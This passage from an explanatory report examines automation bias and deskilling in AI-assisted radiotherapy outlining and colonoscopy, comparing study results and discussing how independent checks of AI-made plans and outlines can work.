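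Yet the corrected drafts of the target and the rectum were generally no closer than the hand-drawn outlines to a reference that three experts had agreed on. The oncologists had become more consistent but not more accurate. The two Edinburgh radiographers also agreed because they had followed the same steps, and in both cases agreement was poor evidence that the work was right.

Reviewers may also edit less as they get used to the software. *Detecting automation bias in AI autocontouring*, a pilot study by Doolan, Karousiou and colleagues at a cancer centre in Cyprus, compared AI drafts with the final outlines for more than 400 patients in 2023 and 2024. For 13 of 14 structures, the four radiographers changed the drafts less than staff had when the centre first tested the software. After the team showed them the figures, the average similarity score between one radiographer's outlines and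 the drafts fell from 0.95 to 0.66 within ten days.

Doolan and colleagues interpret the decline in editing as a sign of automation bias, but it could also be sensible. The Royal College advises against changes that make no difference to the treatment, and radiographers may have learned which ones matter. Someone has to look at the outlines to find out whether the decline has made them worse. Two of Doolan's five co-authors worked for a company, which is another reason to wait for a larger trial.

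### Does using AI weaken unaided skill?

These experiments measured people working with AI, so they did not test for deskilling, a decline in how well people perform without AI. The best-known medical evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

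*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the date determined whether the software was on, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. Nineteen doctors performed them, each of whom had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

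Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the team adjusted for age and sex. However, the number of advanced adenomas found per patient hardly changed, so the missed growths were probably the less dangerous ones.

The study had no comparison group of centres that did not adopt AI, so seasonal changes or a different mix of patients could explain some of the drop, as *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients, which makes a change in the mix hard to rule out. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop, in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of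 AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

Even if AI caused the drop, deskilling may be the wrong name for it. The doctors had practised for 27.6 years on average, so their ability to recognise an adenoma is unlikely to have disappeared in three months. They may have searched less carefully after getting used to software that pointed adenomas out. A lapse of attention might be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but the effect on the patient being examined is the same.

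A later trial in Norway found no such effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across:

| Group | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
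|---|---|---|---|
| 7 doctors with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 doctors with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors did no better or worse without AI than they had at the start. For the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure was 0.69. The Norwegian result is therefore evidence against a drop as large as the Polish one, but a smaller drop is still possible. The trials also differed in what they counted, and some of the less experienced Norwegian doctors did fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the last phase.

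*Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI in only one study, the Polish one. For radiotherapy, the surveys record only respondents' worries. Nearly half of the respondents in *Contouring in transition* feared that trainees would learn less anatomy. A before-and-after study of experienced doctors can detect the loss of a skill, but not trainees' failure to acquire it. The Royal College of Radiologists therefore wants departments to keep enough manual outlining for trainees to learn on real patients.

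### Four conditions for a working check

The accidents with planning computers suggest that a check works only if a separate method exists, someone can carry it out, they practise it, and a discrepancy leads to action. Épinal, by the usual account, had no method that fitted its new wedges. Panama had a method, and physicists who could probably have used it, but no routine of doing so. At Edinburgh the checking program disagreed with the staff, and they changed its inputs. AI-made doses meet these conditions much better than AI-made outlines do:

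| Condition | Dose in a plan made by AI | Outline drawn by AI |
|---|---|---|
| A separate method exists | Yes, recalculation from the physics of the beam | Only a fresh outline by a person or another program |
| Someone can carry it out | Physicists with secondary calculation software | Staff trained to outline by hand |
| They practise it | Yes, if the department recalculates every plan | Less often, as AI drafts more outlines |
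| A discrepancy leads to action | Departments can set a tolerance of a few per cent | Experts disagree too much for a narrow tolerance |

An AI-generated plan is still a list of beam directions, leaf positions and monitor units. A conventional program can calculate the dose from that list regardless of how the AI chose the settings. Independent recalculation can therefore be used almost unchanged, but it has the same limitations as before. It also can't show whether a better plan was possible, such as one that gave the bowel less dose. Planners who have made many plans themselves have some idea of what is achievable, but they may lose it if they only approve finished plans.

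For an outline, the nearest thing to an independent calculation is for a second person to draw it without seeing the AI's version. That uses up the time the software saved, so departments could do it only for a sample of patients. They would also have to decide what counts as an error. A discrepancy in monitor units as large as Edinburgh's could only mean that somebody was wrong, but experienced oncologists can disagree about an outline. In the study by Arjmandi and colleagues, two of them working by hand had an average Dice score of only 0.78 for the same target. A department that investigated every score below 0.9 would spend most of its time on legitimate differences of opinion.

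Another AI program could provide the second outline more cheaply. But it might make the same errors as the first if its developers trained it on similar scans or followed the same drawing conventions, just as two dose programs repeat an error in shared beam data. Researchers are also working on programs that estimate an outline's uncertainty, as in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-based multi-organ contour quality assurance with uncertainty estimation* (2026). Reliable estimates would show reviewers where to look most closely, but most current outlining models lack them.

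Staff at North Staffordshire misunderstood what the computer's figure included. The closest analogy with AI is misunderstanding what an organ's outline includes, because the definition of an organ depends on the treatment. According to the Royal College of Radiologists, planners outline the heart alone for conventional treatment of the oesophagus, but the heart and pulmonary artery together for high-precision treatment of the lung. A program trained on one definition and used where the other applies would accurately outline the wrong structure, and planners would then apply dose limits meant for a different one.

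The analogy is limited because an error in an AI outline is harder to prove. In 1982, one full hand calculation or an afternoon of measurements in a water tank would have proved the North Staffordshire staff wrong. A reviewer who suspects that an AI outline is wrong has to argue from anatomy and the written protocol, and a colleague may reasonably disagree. If an outline leaves out part of a tumour, the effect is as slow to appear as that of an underdose, so many such errors will probably be missing from incident reports.

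### Could AI make treatment safer even if the checks get weaker?

Supporters of faster adoption can point to real benefits. The Royal College of Radiologists (2025) urged the British government to ensure that AI outlining spreads nationally, because it saves clinicians' time and shortens delays for patients. *Potential of E-Learning Interventions and Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Contouring Skills in Radiotherapy* reports a trial that randomly assigned 97 oncologists in low- and middle-income countries to outline head and neck organs by hand or from AI drafts. Without prior teaching, the AI group came closer than the manual group to an expert consensus for five of the eight organs, including the spinal cord and the optic nerve. Electronic transfer of plans had already made copying errors less common.

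A weaker check can still leave patients better off if there are fewer errors to catch. Suppose people outlining by hand make a serious error in 4% of cases and a colleague catches half of them, so 2% of patients are affected. If AI makes a serious error in 1% of cases and a complacent reviewer catches only a quarter of them, 0.75% are affected. These figures are invented, but they show why the unreliability of reviewers is not, on its own, enough reason to object to AI.

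The remaining errors would affect some patients more than others. AI outlining is more likely to fail for people with hip replacements, earlier surgery or unusual anatomy, and a faulty version of the software would make the same mistake in every hospital that installed it. Studies of average accuracy provide little information about such failures. The oncologists in the randomised trial outlined only two cases before the follow-up stage, far too few to reveal a rare failure.

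Temple and Rowbottom, in *Gross failure rates and failure modes for a commercial AI‐based auto‐segmentation algorithm*, looked for large failures in one commercial product's outlines of head and neck organs and found them to be extremely rare. They suggest that hospitals may soon be able to stop inspecting every outline, provided that accurate quality assurance methods are in place. American regulators reasoned similarly in 1991, when they let hospitals check a computer's printout instead of recalculating the dose.

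Testing for rare failures takes far more cases than a single department normally has. If software outlines an organ correctly in all 20 local cases that the Royal College asks for, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 outlines without a failure. Hospitals would have to pool their results to reach that number, and start again whenever the supplier retrained the model.
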